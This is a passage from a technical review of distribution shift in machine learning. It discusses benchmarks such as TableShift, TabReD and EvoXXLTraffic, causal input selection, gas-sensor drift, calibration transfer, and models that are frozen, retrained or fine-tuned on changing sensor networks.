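The correction that Lipton and colleagues proposed differs from both of these methods and needs inputs from the target. TableShift allowed no target data, not even inputs without outcomes, so it tested neither that correction nor importance weighting. Its poor results for robust training are therefore not evidence against either one.

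### Causal inputs against all inputs

Invariant learning assumes that the causes of an outcome predict it equally well everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this directly by choosing the inputs by hand. They used 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, and sorted the inputs based on established medical and social research.

Of the 25 inputs for diagnosing diabetes, they classed four as clearly causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" inputs added those where causation may run both ways, such as weight and exercise. Six inputs, including blood pressure and heart disease, were "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes affects them.

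Models with all inputs were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error, both inside and outside the training domain. The clearly causal inputs held so little information that in seven tasks the models using them mostly predicted the more common outcome. Under the shift, the accuracy of models with clearly causal inputs fell significantly more than that of models with all inputs in seven tasks. It fell less only for hospital mortality, because the causal model predicted the more common outcome.

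Most sensor readings are anti-causal inputs, meaning they are effects of what the model predicts. A model restricted to causal inputs could not use the forest station's smoke sensor, for example. In the five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, these inputs alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two of the five they did extremely badly outside it. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy outside the training domain in all five tasks.

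Automatic methods did no better than selecting inputs by hand. IRM, VREx and three related methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them. Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause in only one of six tasks.

To check whether a mistake in sorting the inputs could explain the result, the researchers removed or added single inputs and tried 500 random subsets per task. Some subsets clearly beat the full set only in the task about pupils' answers, and all of those subsets lacked the same input, the skill that the question tests. This exception does not support causal selection, because that skill is about as clear a cause of a right or wrong answer as any input in the study.

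Nastl and Hardt's findings are weaker evidence against the theory than the headline suggests, and they say themselves that the findings do not contradict it. The theory guarantees that no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal predictor if the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and the shift changes the inputs by any amount but leaves the mechanism behind the outcome alone. Real tables lack some of the causes, and real shifts are often mild. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, the causal inputs won only when the shift was strong. Sensors A and B showed the same trade-off.

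The study therefore tests causal selection as people can practise it, with incomplete knowledge and only the columns available. Its evidence is strong against the narrow causal set but weaker against the wider one, whose fall in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of all inputs in 15 of the 16 tasks. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies on TableShift tasks. After the shift, XGBoost scored 69.9 per cent with the causal inputs, 76.7 with the wider, arguably causal set and 77.0 with all inputs. The plain network scored 69.7, 73.8 and 73.3, so it did slightly better with the wider causal set than with all inputs. These averages come from five random settings per method, without tuning.

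### How often p(y|x) itself changes

Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all inputs works best: under covariate shift, the best predictor for one domain is also the best for the other, and a good standard model comes close to it. But there is much evidence that shifts in tabular data are usually of another kind.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations. Changes in p(y|x) were the main problem in 80 per cent of the 169 pairs of training and target data. Under such changes, accuracy before the shift no longer reliably predicts accuracy after it, which limits the rule that worked on TableShift. One way to recognise a change in p(y|x) is to compare the deployed model's loss on the target data with that of the best model for the target. The two losses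 are close if p(y|x) is the same and the deployed model learned it well.

Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, cautiously suggest that whatever base rates leave unexplained in TableShift may come mainly from covariate shift. Their measure of change in p(y|x) cannot support this, because it does not use the target outcomes. It compares the signals inside a trained network when it receives source inputs and target inputs, so reversing every outcome in the target would leave it unchanged. Its correlation of 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift also depends on two intensive-care tasks, whose values on both measures are thousands of times larger than nearly all the others.

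The later version of the study by Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 60,000 configurations of DRO and of methods for unbalanced classes. In the August 2025 revision, tuning affected a robust method's performance more than the set of distributions it guarded against did. A different tuning budget could therefore reorder published rankings of robust methods.

### Hidden causes and local averages

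Reddy and colleagues offer one explanation for both the frequent changes in p(y|x) and the success of using all inputs, which is that hidden variables affect both the inputs and the outcome. Unmeasured soil moisture at the forest station is one such variable. When the distribution of a hidden variable changes, p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once. An extra input that depends on the hidden variable helps even if it does not cause the outcome, because it carries information about that variable.

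In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope because of how the environments were positioned relative to one another. IRM, VREx and group DRO gave similarly wrong results. A regression that also received summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of its inputs, recovered the correct direction, and using a proxy for the hidden variable reduced the error further.

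The idea carries over to altered sensors. In an invented example, many stations estimate the true temperature from one thermometer each. The true temperature varies over time with a variance of 1, and each thermometer has a fixed offset, which also has a variance of 1 across stations. A single model for all stations does best by halving each reading's deviation from the overall average, which gives a mean squared error of 0.50. If the model also receives each station's average reading, it can subtract the offset, and the error falls to zero. This assumes that all stations have the same true average. If those averages also vary with a variance of 1, the error is 0.67 with the reading alone and 0.50 with the station average added. Some error remains because a warm site and a thermometer that reads high can produce the same average.

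The general theory in the paper is less convincing than the simulation. Reddy and colleagues argue that under hidden confounding a model should extract as much information as it can within each environment. When inputs cause the outcome, their proof requires that knowing the outcome never makes the inputs less informative about the environment, and that knowing the inputs never makes the outcome more informative about it. When the outcome causes the inputs, both conditions are reversed. These two changes in informativeness are always equal, by a basic identity of information theory, so in either case both conditions hold only when both changes are zero. On most of its data sets, the paper also reports changes in p(y|x) larger than the maximum possible for a yes-or-no outcome. The simulation shows that hidden variables can produce the pattern Nastl and Hardt found, but how much of that pattern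 they do produce is still unknown.

Adding background knowledge is another way to make up for missing variables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* uses a language model to convert each row into an embedding, which can include facts about the place that no column records. For a sensor network, the equivalent might be a note on each site's altitude, vegetation and instruments.

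### Splits by time

The shifts in TableShift are mostly abrupt, from one group to another. Deployed models more often encounter gradual change, and Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) built the *TabReD* benchmark for that case. It has eight large tables from industry, covering topics such as loan defaults, grocery deliveries and travel times. Models are trained on the earlier records and tested on the later ones.

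Most earlier benchmarks split their rows at random, which puts rows from the same afternoon into both the training and test data, so a model can do well by memorizing that afternoon. Among 100 commonly used tables, Rubachev and colleagues found 11 with leaked information, including one on bike rentals and one on electricity. Another 53 probably needed a split by time, but only 15 of those had the timestamps to make one possible.

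The ranking of models depended on how the data were split. XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on most of the data sets when the test records came from a later period. Models that look up similar training rows had done well on older benchmarks but generally did poorly here, perhaps because old rows become less useful for prediction as conditions change. Boosted trees and a plain network with a better encoding of numbers performed best overall.

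Rubachev and colleagues also tested CORAL, with the training period split into nine consecutive domains, and refitting the last layer of a trained network on the most recent fifth of the training data. Neither remedy for shift improved on the plain network overall.

Tracking a model's error over time can also be misleading. On the loan-default dataset, the models' errors fell during the test period even though the data were shifting, and the paper suggests that the outcomes may simply have become easier to predict. A frozen model can therefore be losing accuracy to the shift even while its error falls, and measuring that loss requires a comparison with a model trained on recent data.

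### The tasks closest to sensor data

One of the eight datasets in TabReD comes partly from instruments. The task is to forecast temperature from 98 inputs, which are weather station measurements and the outputs of physical forecast models. The table gives the root mean squared error on a later period.

| Method | Error on later data | Compared with the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1.463 | −5.5% |
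| Plain neural network | 1.547 | – |
| Network with last layer refitted on recent data | 1.551 | +0.3% |
| Network with CORAL | 1.559 | +0.8% |
| Linear model | 1.768 | +14.3% |

Choosing a better ordinary model improved accuracy by several times as much as either remedy reduced it. The inputs include physical forecasts, which may soften any shift because they already reflect the current state of the atmosphere. A network that has only its own instruments would not have these forecasts.

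TableShift's intensive-care tasks use hospital records with thousands of inputs per patient, including readings from bedside monitors. When the model had to predict a long stay for patients with another type of insurance, CatBoost's accuracy fell from 71.0 to 67.4 per cent. The networks trained with IRM, CORAL and group DRO all scored 54.4 per cent on these patients, the same as always predicting the more common outcome. They had also done little better than guessing that outcome for patients with the original type of insurance, so the shift does not explain their low accuracy. With so many inputs and under 9,000 training rows, CatBoost's boosted trees were the only one of these four methods to learn something useful.

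Neither shift was defined by a change of instruments. A patient's insurance does not affect how a heart monitor works, and TabReD does not report whether any weather station changed its thermometer. The list of inputs also stays fixed in all these benchmarks, whereas it changes in a sensor network when a sensor fails or is added. Most of the tasks also depend on laws, habits and institutions. For example, the reasons people receive food stamps vary by region, unlike the physics of smoke. Changes in p(y|x) may therefore be rarer in a sensor network whose instruments stay the same than in these benchmarks. Such changes are almost certain after a replacement or recalibration, but then they have a physical cause that a technician can measure and often undo.

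The finding most likely to carry over to sensor networks is that invariant training needs many varied environments to make up for the information it discards. Rosenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by theory, and few sensor networks have records from such varied environments. The poor results do not extend to the time-series adaptation methods that He and colleagues and *ADATIME* study, which use unlabelled readings from the new wearer or device that TableShift withheld. Those methods need to be compared with an unadapted model on recordings from motion or physiological sensors.

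An operator can easily adapt the design of these benchmarks by holding back an entire site, or everything recorded after a particular recalibration, instead of random rows. The operator can then compare the remedies with a well-tuned ordinary model on the held-back data. With only one or two sensor replacements on record, such a test gives weak evidence about how the remedies will perform after the next one, but it does include the kind of change that will happen again in the network.

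## Long recordings of ageing and replaced sensors

To measure how well a model performs as its sensors age, researchers have to keep the same sensors running for months or years, or return to a site later with a new device. Few have done so, and much of the work on drift uses data from one array of gas sensors in San Diego.

### One gas-sensor array over three years

Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, exposed 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases over three years. Each sensor contains a heated layer whose electrical resistance changes when gas reaches it. Different types of sensor respond differently to the same gas, so a classifier can learn to recognise each gas by the pattern of responses it produces across the array. As the layer ages and becomes contaminated, the same gas produces a different pattern. *Long-term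 drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) calls this first-order drift, and uses "second-order drift" for the effects of uncontrolled temperature, humidity and other conditions.

*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes an array of 16 sensors, four each of four commercial types, in a 60 ml chamber. Each measurement consisted of 50 seconds of clean air, 100 seconds of one gas and 200 seconds of clean air again. Eight numbers summarise each sensor's response, so a model receives 128 features. The 13,910 measurements form ten batches in chronological order.

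Classifying gases is easy within a single batch. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) lists cross-validated accuracies between 98.9 and 100 per cent for the first nine batches. Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, trained networks on one batch and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell as the time between the training and test batches increased.

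The remedy that Vergara and colleagues proposed is an ensemble. To classify batch T, it trains one support vector machine (SVM) on each earlier batch and adds up their votes:

prediction = Σ β_i · f_i(x), summed over batches i = 1 to T − 1

The weight β_i is classifier i's accuracy on batch T − 1, because the most recent batch is probably the most similar to the next. The method therefore needs correctly labelled measurements from every batch up to the last one.

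Warner and colleagues rebuilt this ensemble and compared it with two alternatives that use the same labels. They left out toluene, which is missing from batches 3 to 5. The table's measurement counts and ammonia shares are calculated from Fonollosa and colleagues' figures for the other five gases.

| Batch | Months | Measurements | Ammonia | SVM ensemble | Ensemble of networks | One network, all earlier batches |
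|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 17% | 69.8% | 92.1% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 7% | 77.7% | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 32% | 63.1% | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 1,833 | 33% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 95.9% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,045 | 21% | 82.3% | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 276 | 52% | 93.4% | 67.9% | 83.9% |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 369 | 21% | 79.4% | 86.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 36 | 3,000 | 20% | 55.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% |
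| Average | | | | 76.4% | 84.0% | 86.9% |

Using neural networks instead of SVMs raises average accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, and training one network on all the earlier data adds another 2.9. Perhaps the pooled data help because a pattern that holds in only one batch does little to reduce the training error. The averages weight all batches equally, so the 161 measurements of batch 4 count as much as the 3,000 of batch 10. If every measurement counts equally, the SVM ensemble scores about 74 per cent and the single network about 83.

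Another version of the network first processes labelled examples of each gas from the earlier batches, in order, to learn how the sensors are changing. It averages 88.2 per cent, and its largest gain, 4.3 points, is in batch 9.

The frozen network that Landers trained without a slope penalty reached only 57.6 per cent. The two tests have different designs, so the gap shows only roughly how much newer labelled batches help.

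### Problems with the recording and with random splits

The proportions of the gases vary between batches, so accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to the sensors. Ammonia makes up 7 per cent of batch 4 and 52 per cent of batch 8. The SVM ensemble does best on batch 8, possibly because it recognises ammonia well. Concentrations also vary. Fonollosa and colleagues report that an experimental error made some of them lower than intended, mainly in batch 7.

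The effects of the sensors' age are also hard to separate from those of their treatment. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) mentions a deliberate five-month gap in recording, meant to contaminate the array. This is probably the gap before batch 10, the batch on which three of the four models of Warner and colleagues have their lowest accuracy. If so, batch 10 tests recovery from contamination as well as three years of ageing.

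The data set and its documentation also have weaknesses. The UCI Machine Learning Repository dates the recording from January 2007 to February 2011, which is 50 months, not 36. *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, from 2026, gives January 2008 as the start. In October 2013, the repository corrected corrupted values in the last 120 lines of batch 10, so earlier results for that batch may contain the error. Wörner and colleagues object that the data set contains only extracted features. Without the raw signals, nobody can check whether other features would have drifted less.

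The recording by Wörner and colleagues supplies the raw signals of 62 sensors over 12 months, but they measured the samples in the same order every day to keep everything except long-term drift constant. Any change within the day, such as residue from the previous sample, therefore always affects the same substances, and a classifier could partly learn to recognise a sample's position in the sequence rather than its substance. The San Diego group avoided this problem by injecting its gases in random order. Wörner and colleagues did measure ethanol twice a day, at the start and in the middle, so an analyst can estimate the size of the effect from those pairs.

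Schaller and colleagues criticise how other researchers use the San Diego data. Like the random splits in older tabular benchmarks, random cross-validation lets a model learn from the same period it is tested on. They propose training on the first batches and testing on the last, or adding batches one at a time in order. The within-batch accuracies of 99 per cent and the much lower accuracies in the table support their criticism. It does not apply to all earlier work, since Warner and colleagues tested each model only on a later batch.

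### Drift compensation since 2025

For their chronological test, Schaller and colleagues use software that automatically searches through model types, settings and ways of preparing the data, then combines the best candidates. They report an improvement of about 16 per cent over all the other models they tried. The approach assumes that drift in the later batches continues a pattern found in the early ones, which may well be true of slow ageing but would not be true of sudden contamination or a replaced sensor.

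Landers provides a more direct test of whether early drift predicts later drift. Penalising slopes along the four directions of early drift worked better than penalising them along ten random sets of four directions, so the drift evidently continued partly in its earlier directions. Adding a weaker penalty on all other directions, to guard against drift in a new direction, lowered both the loss and its variation over time in all ten paired training runs.

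*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) combines two networks. The first keeps adapting as readings arrive, and the second, called a reservoir, has many fixed random connections. The paper reports that the combination did better on the San Diego data than the ensemble of Vergara and colleagues, a correction based on principal components, and a standard domain adaptation method. It also did better than an enlarged reservoir alone, so the adaptive network seems to help. But the ensemble is a weak baseline. Warner and colleagues had already beaten it by more than ten points with one small network, and *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) found that networks trained on only the first two batches generally beat it too.

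The San Diego recording does not fully represent sensor drift in practice, although Schaller and colleagues consider it the only data set that does. Its sensors spent the three years in a sealed laboratory chamber, with one pure gas at a time. They also shared a single chamber and history, so the 13,910 measurements describe how one array aged, but not how differently a second one would age. Wörner and colleagues describe a later recording by the San Diego group, with nine boards of eight sensors each in a wind tunnel. The boards stood in different places and received unequal amounts of gas, so differences between devices are mixed with differences in exposure.

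### Calibration transfer to a replacement unit

A new sensor rarely gives exactly the same readings as the worn one it replaces, even when both are the same make and model. *Calibration transfer* corrects the new unit's readings so that the old predictive model can continue to use them. The operator measures a few reference samples on both units, fits a formula that converts new readings to old ones, and applies it to everything the new unit records. If the old unit has already failed, the operator can measure samples of known concentration on the new unit alone, provided the old unit's readings at those concentrations are on record. Learning from an overlap period works in a similar way, but the readings the two sets share depend on the weather, whereas in calibration transfer the operator chooses the samples and can cover the whole range in an afternoon.

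The simplest correction adjusts an offset and a gain for each sensor. Zhou, Minami and Yoshikawa (2026), in *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals*, attribute offset shifts to contamination, temperature drift and electronic bias, and gain changes to poisoning, a degraded coating and amplifier errors. Their network can help show when a correction is needed, because it uses physical equations to constrain its reconstruction of the signals from 12 sensor channels, and a faulty channel no longer matches its reconstruction. They tested this with artificial faults in one channel, not with aged sensors.

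An invented example shows how many samples such a correction needs. The old unit reads the concentration x exactly, and concentrations between 0 and 10 parts per million are equally common. The new unit reads 0.8x + 2, plus random noise with a variance of 0.04. The operator measures half of the reference samples at 0 and half at 10, and fits a straight line.

| Reference samples | Mean squared error of the corrected reading |
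|---|---|
| None | 1.37 |
| 1, in clean air, offset only | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.07 |

Two samples remove most of the error, and using more than four reduces it little further because the new unit's own noise keeps the error from falling below 0.0625. A single check in clean air slightly increases the error. The new unit reads too high at low concentrations, and its low gain partly cancels this offset at higher ones, so removing only the offset leaves all readings too low.

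A correction needs more samples if it adjusts each sensor using the readings of the others as well. For the 128 features of the San Diego array, a full linear map with constants needs at least 129 samples to have a unique solution. Fitting a separate line for each feature takes only two samples, but it ignores any change in how the sensors respond relative to one another. The gain of metal-oxide sensors may also differ between gases, so a correction fitted with ethanol may not suit ammonia. Rodriguez-Lujan and colleagues (2014) also used the San Diego recordings to study how to calibrate an array with as few experiments as possible.

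A study of differences between units needs recordings from several units over a short period. *A Dual-Model Framework with Gramian Angular Field and Spatio-Temporal Attention* uses data from five identical units with eight sensors each. The 640 recordings cover four gases at ten concentrations, with about three recordings per unit, on average, for each combination. They span only 22 days, so ageing is less likely to be mistaken for differences between units.

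*Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning* uses 102,178 samples from an array that had aged for 30 days, partly to recalibrate a model with a few examples. At 20 samples per second, that is about 85 minutes of data from one measurement cycle on one array. Neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so the calibration test covers far fewer independent conditions than the sample count suggests.

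### Air-quality sensors beside a road

Low-cost air-quality sensors are exposed to traffic fumes and changing weather, and nobody controls the gas mixture. *Variational Autoencoder for Calibration* (2025) describes a widely used recording that De Vito and colleagues made at road level in a polluted Italian city. It contains 9,358 hourly averages from five metal-oxide sensors, covering about 13 months. A certified analyser beside the sensors measured the true concentrations of carbon monoxide, benzene, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants.

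The recording shows sensor drift, concept drift and *cross-sensitivity*, where a sensor intended for one gas also responds to others. Cross-sensitivity makes a field calibration depend on local conditions. For example, if the carbon monoxide sensor also reacts to nitrogen oxides, and the two gases rise and fall together in winter traffic, a model can predict carbon monoxide well from the combined response. When the mixture changes, the predictions become wrong even though the sensor has not changed. Comparing the predictions with the analyser's readings reveals the error, but this comparison alone cannot show whether the sensor or the mixture caused it.

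Žliobaitė used these data to show that two models with similar accuracy can give systematically different estimates. Both models are linear and estimate air temperature from absolute humidity, relative humidity and two gas sensors, but each uses a different pair of gas sensors. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60 per cent of the rows and tested them on the last 20 per cent, leaving a gap between the two periods. Their errors were comparable in both periods, and added noise affected them similarly. But the difference between their estimates in the test period varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that such models may predict well but are not interchangeable as instruments.

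This can happen with the two counters before the junction. The models 1.8·X1 and 1.8·X2 have the same mean squared error, 0.61, but the average squared difference between their predictions is 1.30. If counter 1 develops an offset of 0.5, the error of the first model rises to 1.42 and that of the second stays at 0.61. Because the two models were equally accurate before the fault, their past errors could not be used to predict which would fail. An operator who runs both models can detect the fault without outcome data, because the average difference between their predictions moves from 0 to 0.9. As with the statistical tests on two counters, the operator cannot tell from this comparison which counter is faulty.

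Žliobaitė's experiment does not show how much of the disagreement came from changes over time. The plot covers only the later period, so the disagreement there cannot be compared with any earlier disagreement. The task is also unusual because absolute and relative humidity together determine temperature almost exactly, but the relationship is nonlinear and a linear model can only approximate it. Some of the disagreement may come from the two models approximating it differently. The published code also drops every hour in which any column has a gap, including columns that neither model uses, so one column with long gaps could make the period much shorter than 13 months.

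### A mine re-measured after 34 months

In the San Diego data, the list of gases stayed nearly the same. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) covers a case in which many of the outcomes disappeared. Its models estimate a person's position in an old silver mine in Germany, where satellite navigation does not work. Ore veins slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field, and a smartphone's magnetometer records these distortions as the person walks. Markers about 25 metres apart divided the galleries into segments. Most segments count as two classes, one for each walking direction, which gives 95 classes.

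The researchers measured performance by *macro precision*, the share of a model's predictions of each class that were right, averaged over all classes. A class that the model never predicted counted as zero. They first compared three ways of testing, using 112 matched sets of model settings. Median precision was 0.992 when training and test data came from the same walks, 0.797 when the test data came from a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when the person was new as well. The first figure is inflated because the recordings were cut into overlapping windows, and neighbouring windows can share more than 99 per cent of their readings.

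After 34 months, the researchers returned with a phone that had not been on sale when the models were trained, and tested the models without retraining them. On the sections that were still accessible, the three groups of models had almost the same median precision (0.333, 0.342 and 0.343). The stricter tests had given a more realistic forecast but had not produced better models.

Only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible. The table shows how the result for the best-performing type of input, the three components of the magnetic field, depends on what is counted. These models had been trained without data from the person who made the new recordings.

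| Test | Macro precision |
|---|---|
| Training campaign, new person and phone, 95 classes | 0.656 |
| 34 months later, averaged over all 95 classes | 0.187 |
| 34 months later, averaged over the 42 accessible classes | 0.422 |
| The same, with adjacent segments counted as correct | 0.636 |

The raw fall is about 47 percentage points, and half of it, 23.5 points, comes from how the score is averaged. The 53 inaccessible classes each contribute a zero, so even a model that made no mistakes would have scored only 42/95, or 0.442. This part of the fall is due to the changed set of outcomes and would have occurred even with perfect sensors.

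Counting adjacent segments as correct recovers another 21.4 points. This allowance is reasonable because the markers had gone and the team had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks, so a prediction could be wrong only because a boundary had moved by a few metres. But Platte and colleagues calculate that guessing would produce about half of this gain. Under 28 per cent of the wrong predictions were in an adjacent segment, and the median error was four segments, or roughly 100 metres. The team therefore considers the remaining 2.1 points too optimistic an estimate of the real change in the magnetic patterns, and defends only the upper limit of 23.4 points.

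Precision calculated only on the accessible classes can hide errors, because it leaves out predictions that fall in the missing classes. With one type of input it was 0.355, slightly better than the 0.340 with another. But the first input led to 42 per cent of predictions falling in sections that the walk never entered, compared with 12 per cent for the second, and only 22.7 per cent of its predictions were correct, compared with 31.2 per cent. In a rescue, these misplaced predictions would send people to the wrong part of the mine. If an operator knows that a section is closed, the software can exclude it, which amounts to a label-shift correction with a weight of zero for that class.

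Even the upper limit of 23.4 points may include loss caused by the new phone as well as by changes in the mine's magnetic field. The distortions that reveal a position lie between −0.72 and 1.21 microtesla, and phone magnetometers have errors of 0.1 to 0.45 microtesla. The new phone was at the noisy end of this range on one axis. The re-measurement consisted of two walks by one person with that phone, about 20 minutes of data. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 299 times and obtained nearly the same result each time. This rules out an unlucky training run but doesn't show how a second phone would have performed. If the surveyor had also carried one of the original phones, comparing the two would have shown how much of the loss came from the replacement.

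## Traffic-sensor archives: frozen, retrained and updated models

California's transport department has stored five-minute vehicle counts from thousands of highway detectors for more than two decades, a much larger record than those from the San Diego array or the German mine. In *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026) organised these counts into a benchmark for forecasting traffic in a network whose sensors change from year to year.

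### Yearly catalogues of a changing network

EvoXXLTraffic covers nine districts, with up to 27 years of records (1999 to 2025). For each district and year, it contains a catalogue of sensors, their vehicle counts, and a graph linking nearby sensors. The catalogue lists the sensors with records on 1 January or, in a district's first year, on the first day with data. A sensor installed in February therefore first appears in the next year's catalogue.

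The catalogues for 2025 list 19,672 sensors in total. District 4, called PEMS04, grew from 1,266 to 4,110 sensors, and PEMS05 grew from 6 to 572. (The experiments with simulated outages used small subsets published under similar names.)

A study that needs the same sensors in every year has to discard most of this network. Only 703 of the 4,110 sensors in PEMS04 appear in every catalogue since 2002. In PEMS05, none of the 572 sensors listed in 2025 appears in every catalogue since 2005, but the 2005 catalogue had only six sensors. Of the 572, 240 appear in every catalogue since 2018.

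The catalogues do not include reasons for the changes. A sensor may be absent because technicians removed it or because its records for that day are missing. The instrument behind an identification number may also have changed, and Yin, Xue and colleagues have not verified whether stations moved or numbers were reassigned to other stations. The archive therefore shows changes in the set of features clearly but provides little information about changes to the features themselves.

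Scoring traffic forecasts against later readings from the same detector also hides altered features. If a replacement detector counts 10 per cent too many vehicles, the model's inputs and the outcomes it is scored against both rise by 10 per cent. The model can then predict the readings accurately and still be wrong about the traffic. At the forest station, by contrast, the outcomes come from rangers' reports, which do not depend on the sensors.

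### Frozen, retrained and fine-tuned models

Each yearly task uses the first 31 days with data. The model trains on about 19 days, the next six determine when training stops, and the last six are for testing. The model uses the past hour of readings to forecast the next hour in five-minute steps. Error is measured as mean absolute error (MAE), in vehicles per sensor per five minutes, averaged over all years.

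Four of the methods use the same forecasting model and differ only in how they update it. The frozen model is trained only on the first year. Retraining fits a new model every year. Fine-tuning continues to train the previous year's model, using the forecast errors of either all sensors or only those that were absent the year before. The table compares these methods with repeating the last reading for the whole hour and with PECPM, which stores 64 typical traffic patterns and retrieves the most relevant ones for each forecast.

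| Method | PEMS04, all sensors | PEMS04, new sensors | PEMS05, all sensors | PEMS05, new sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first year | 42.1 | 41.5 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| Repeating the last reading | 27.7 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| Retraining every year | 22.1 | 18.7 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on new sensors | 23.7 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuning on all sensors | 21.4 | 18.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
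| PECPM | 20.8 | 17.3 | 13.5 | 10.0 |

On both networks, the frozen model does much worse than repeating the last reading, which needs no training. With any of the yearly updates, the model's error is lower than that of repeating the last reading.

Fine-tuning on all sensors is more accurate and faster than retraining. For the 24 years of PEMS04, it took 46 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 104 minutes for retraining and 36 for fine-tuning on new sensors only. In all nine districts, its error was slightly lower than that of retraining in every repeated run, by 0.3 to 0.7 vehicles on average.

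The likely reason is that 19 days of data are not enough to learn everything useful about a network, while a fine-tuned model keeps some of what it learned in earlier years. Consistent with this, when Yin, Xue and colleagues started the fine-tuned model afresh in 2018, its average error up to 2025 was 2.2 per cent higher in PEMS05 and 3.4 per cent higher in PEMS06 than that of a model fine-tuned every year since 2005. A model retrained on several years of stored data might close this gap, but the benchmark does not include one.

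### The ranking in other districts

PECPM has the lowest error of all 13 methods on PEMS04 but ranks eighth on PEMS05. Its low rank there comes from the early years, when the district had few sensors. From 2018 to 2025, its error on PEMS05 is nearly the same as that of fine-tuning on all sensors.

Only seven of the methods ran in every district, and PECPM was not one of them. Of these seven, fine-tuning on all sensors had the lowest error in eight districts, and a method called EAC was slightly better in the remaining one, PEMS12 (15.1 against 15.2). EAC freezes the main part of the network after the first year and then updates only a small set of parameters for each sensor. On PEMS04, EAC's error ranged from 22.4 to 28.0 across five runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a single run would have been an unreliable measure of its accuracy.

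The PEMS04 ranking also depends on how researchers implement the methods. *EvoST* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark on the same archive, reports an average error on PEMS04 of 25.2 for PECPM and 21.0 for fine-tuning on all sensors, which reverses the order in the table. The two papers average errors over the hour differently and prepare the inputs differently, but neither difference would obviously favour one method so strongly. TGCN's error is 130.5 in the first paper, barely better than always predicting the training average, and 23.6 in the second. Yin, Xue and colleagues treat their high figure as a failed fit, not as evidence about the method. Fine-tuning on all sensors beats retraining in both papers, so that result is more reliable.

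The choice of forecasting model affected error more than the choice between retraining and fine-tuning. In the benchmark of Yin, Lin and colleagues, a Transformer called STAEFormer had an error of 19.4 on PEMS04 when retrained each year. The simpler model had an error of 21.6 with yearly retraining and 21.0 with yearly fine-tuning. On the industrial tables in TabReD, a better ordinary model also helped more than a remedy for shift.

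A general-purpose forecasting model trained on other time series can also reduce the need for local training. Chronos-2, one such model, had an error of 21.6 on PEMS04 without any training on that network, the same as the simple model retrained every year. But its error was 12 per cent higher than the retrained model's on PEMS05 and 65 per cent higher on a network in New South Wales.

### Causes of the frozen model's error

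The frozen model's high error has several causes. Traffic changed after 2002. The network gained thousands of sensors on roads that were not in the model's training data, and some of the old detectors may have drifted or been replaced. Yearly retraining corrects for all these changes at once, so the difference between 42.1 and 22.1 does not show how much each cause contributed.

The first year's data were also unusually poor. Only 16 per cent of the possible test readings for PEMS04 in 2002 were valid, and the frozen model for PEMS05 was trained on data from only six sensors. An operator would probably not deploy a model trained on such data and then leave it unchanged for two decades. The extra error from freezing the model varies greatly between districts. Compared with yearly retraining, the frozen model's error is 25 per cent higher in PEMS12, which began with 1,783 sensors, and five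 times as high in PEMS10, which began with 45. Starting with many sensors does not guarantee a small difference, since the frozen model's error is more than twice as high in PEMS07, which began with 3,215.

Scoring the frozen model only on sensors present in every year would remove the effect of unfamiliar locations, but it would not separate the effects of changes in traffic from those of changes in the instruments.

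### New sensors and long-lived sensors

The results for new sensors measure how well a model learns a sensor from a few weeks of data. Every method except the frozen model had already trained on those sensors' readings from the current year, so the test does not cover the first days after installation. "New" means absent from the previous year's catalogue, so some of these sensors were returning from earlier years. Excluding the returning sensors does not change the ranking of the best methods on PEMS04.

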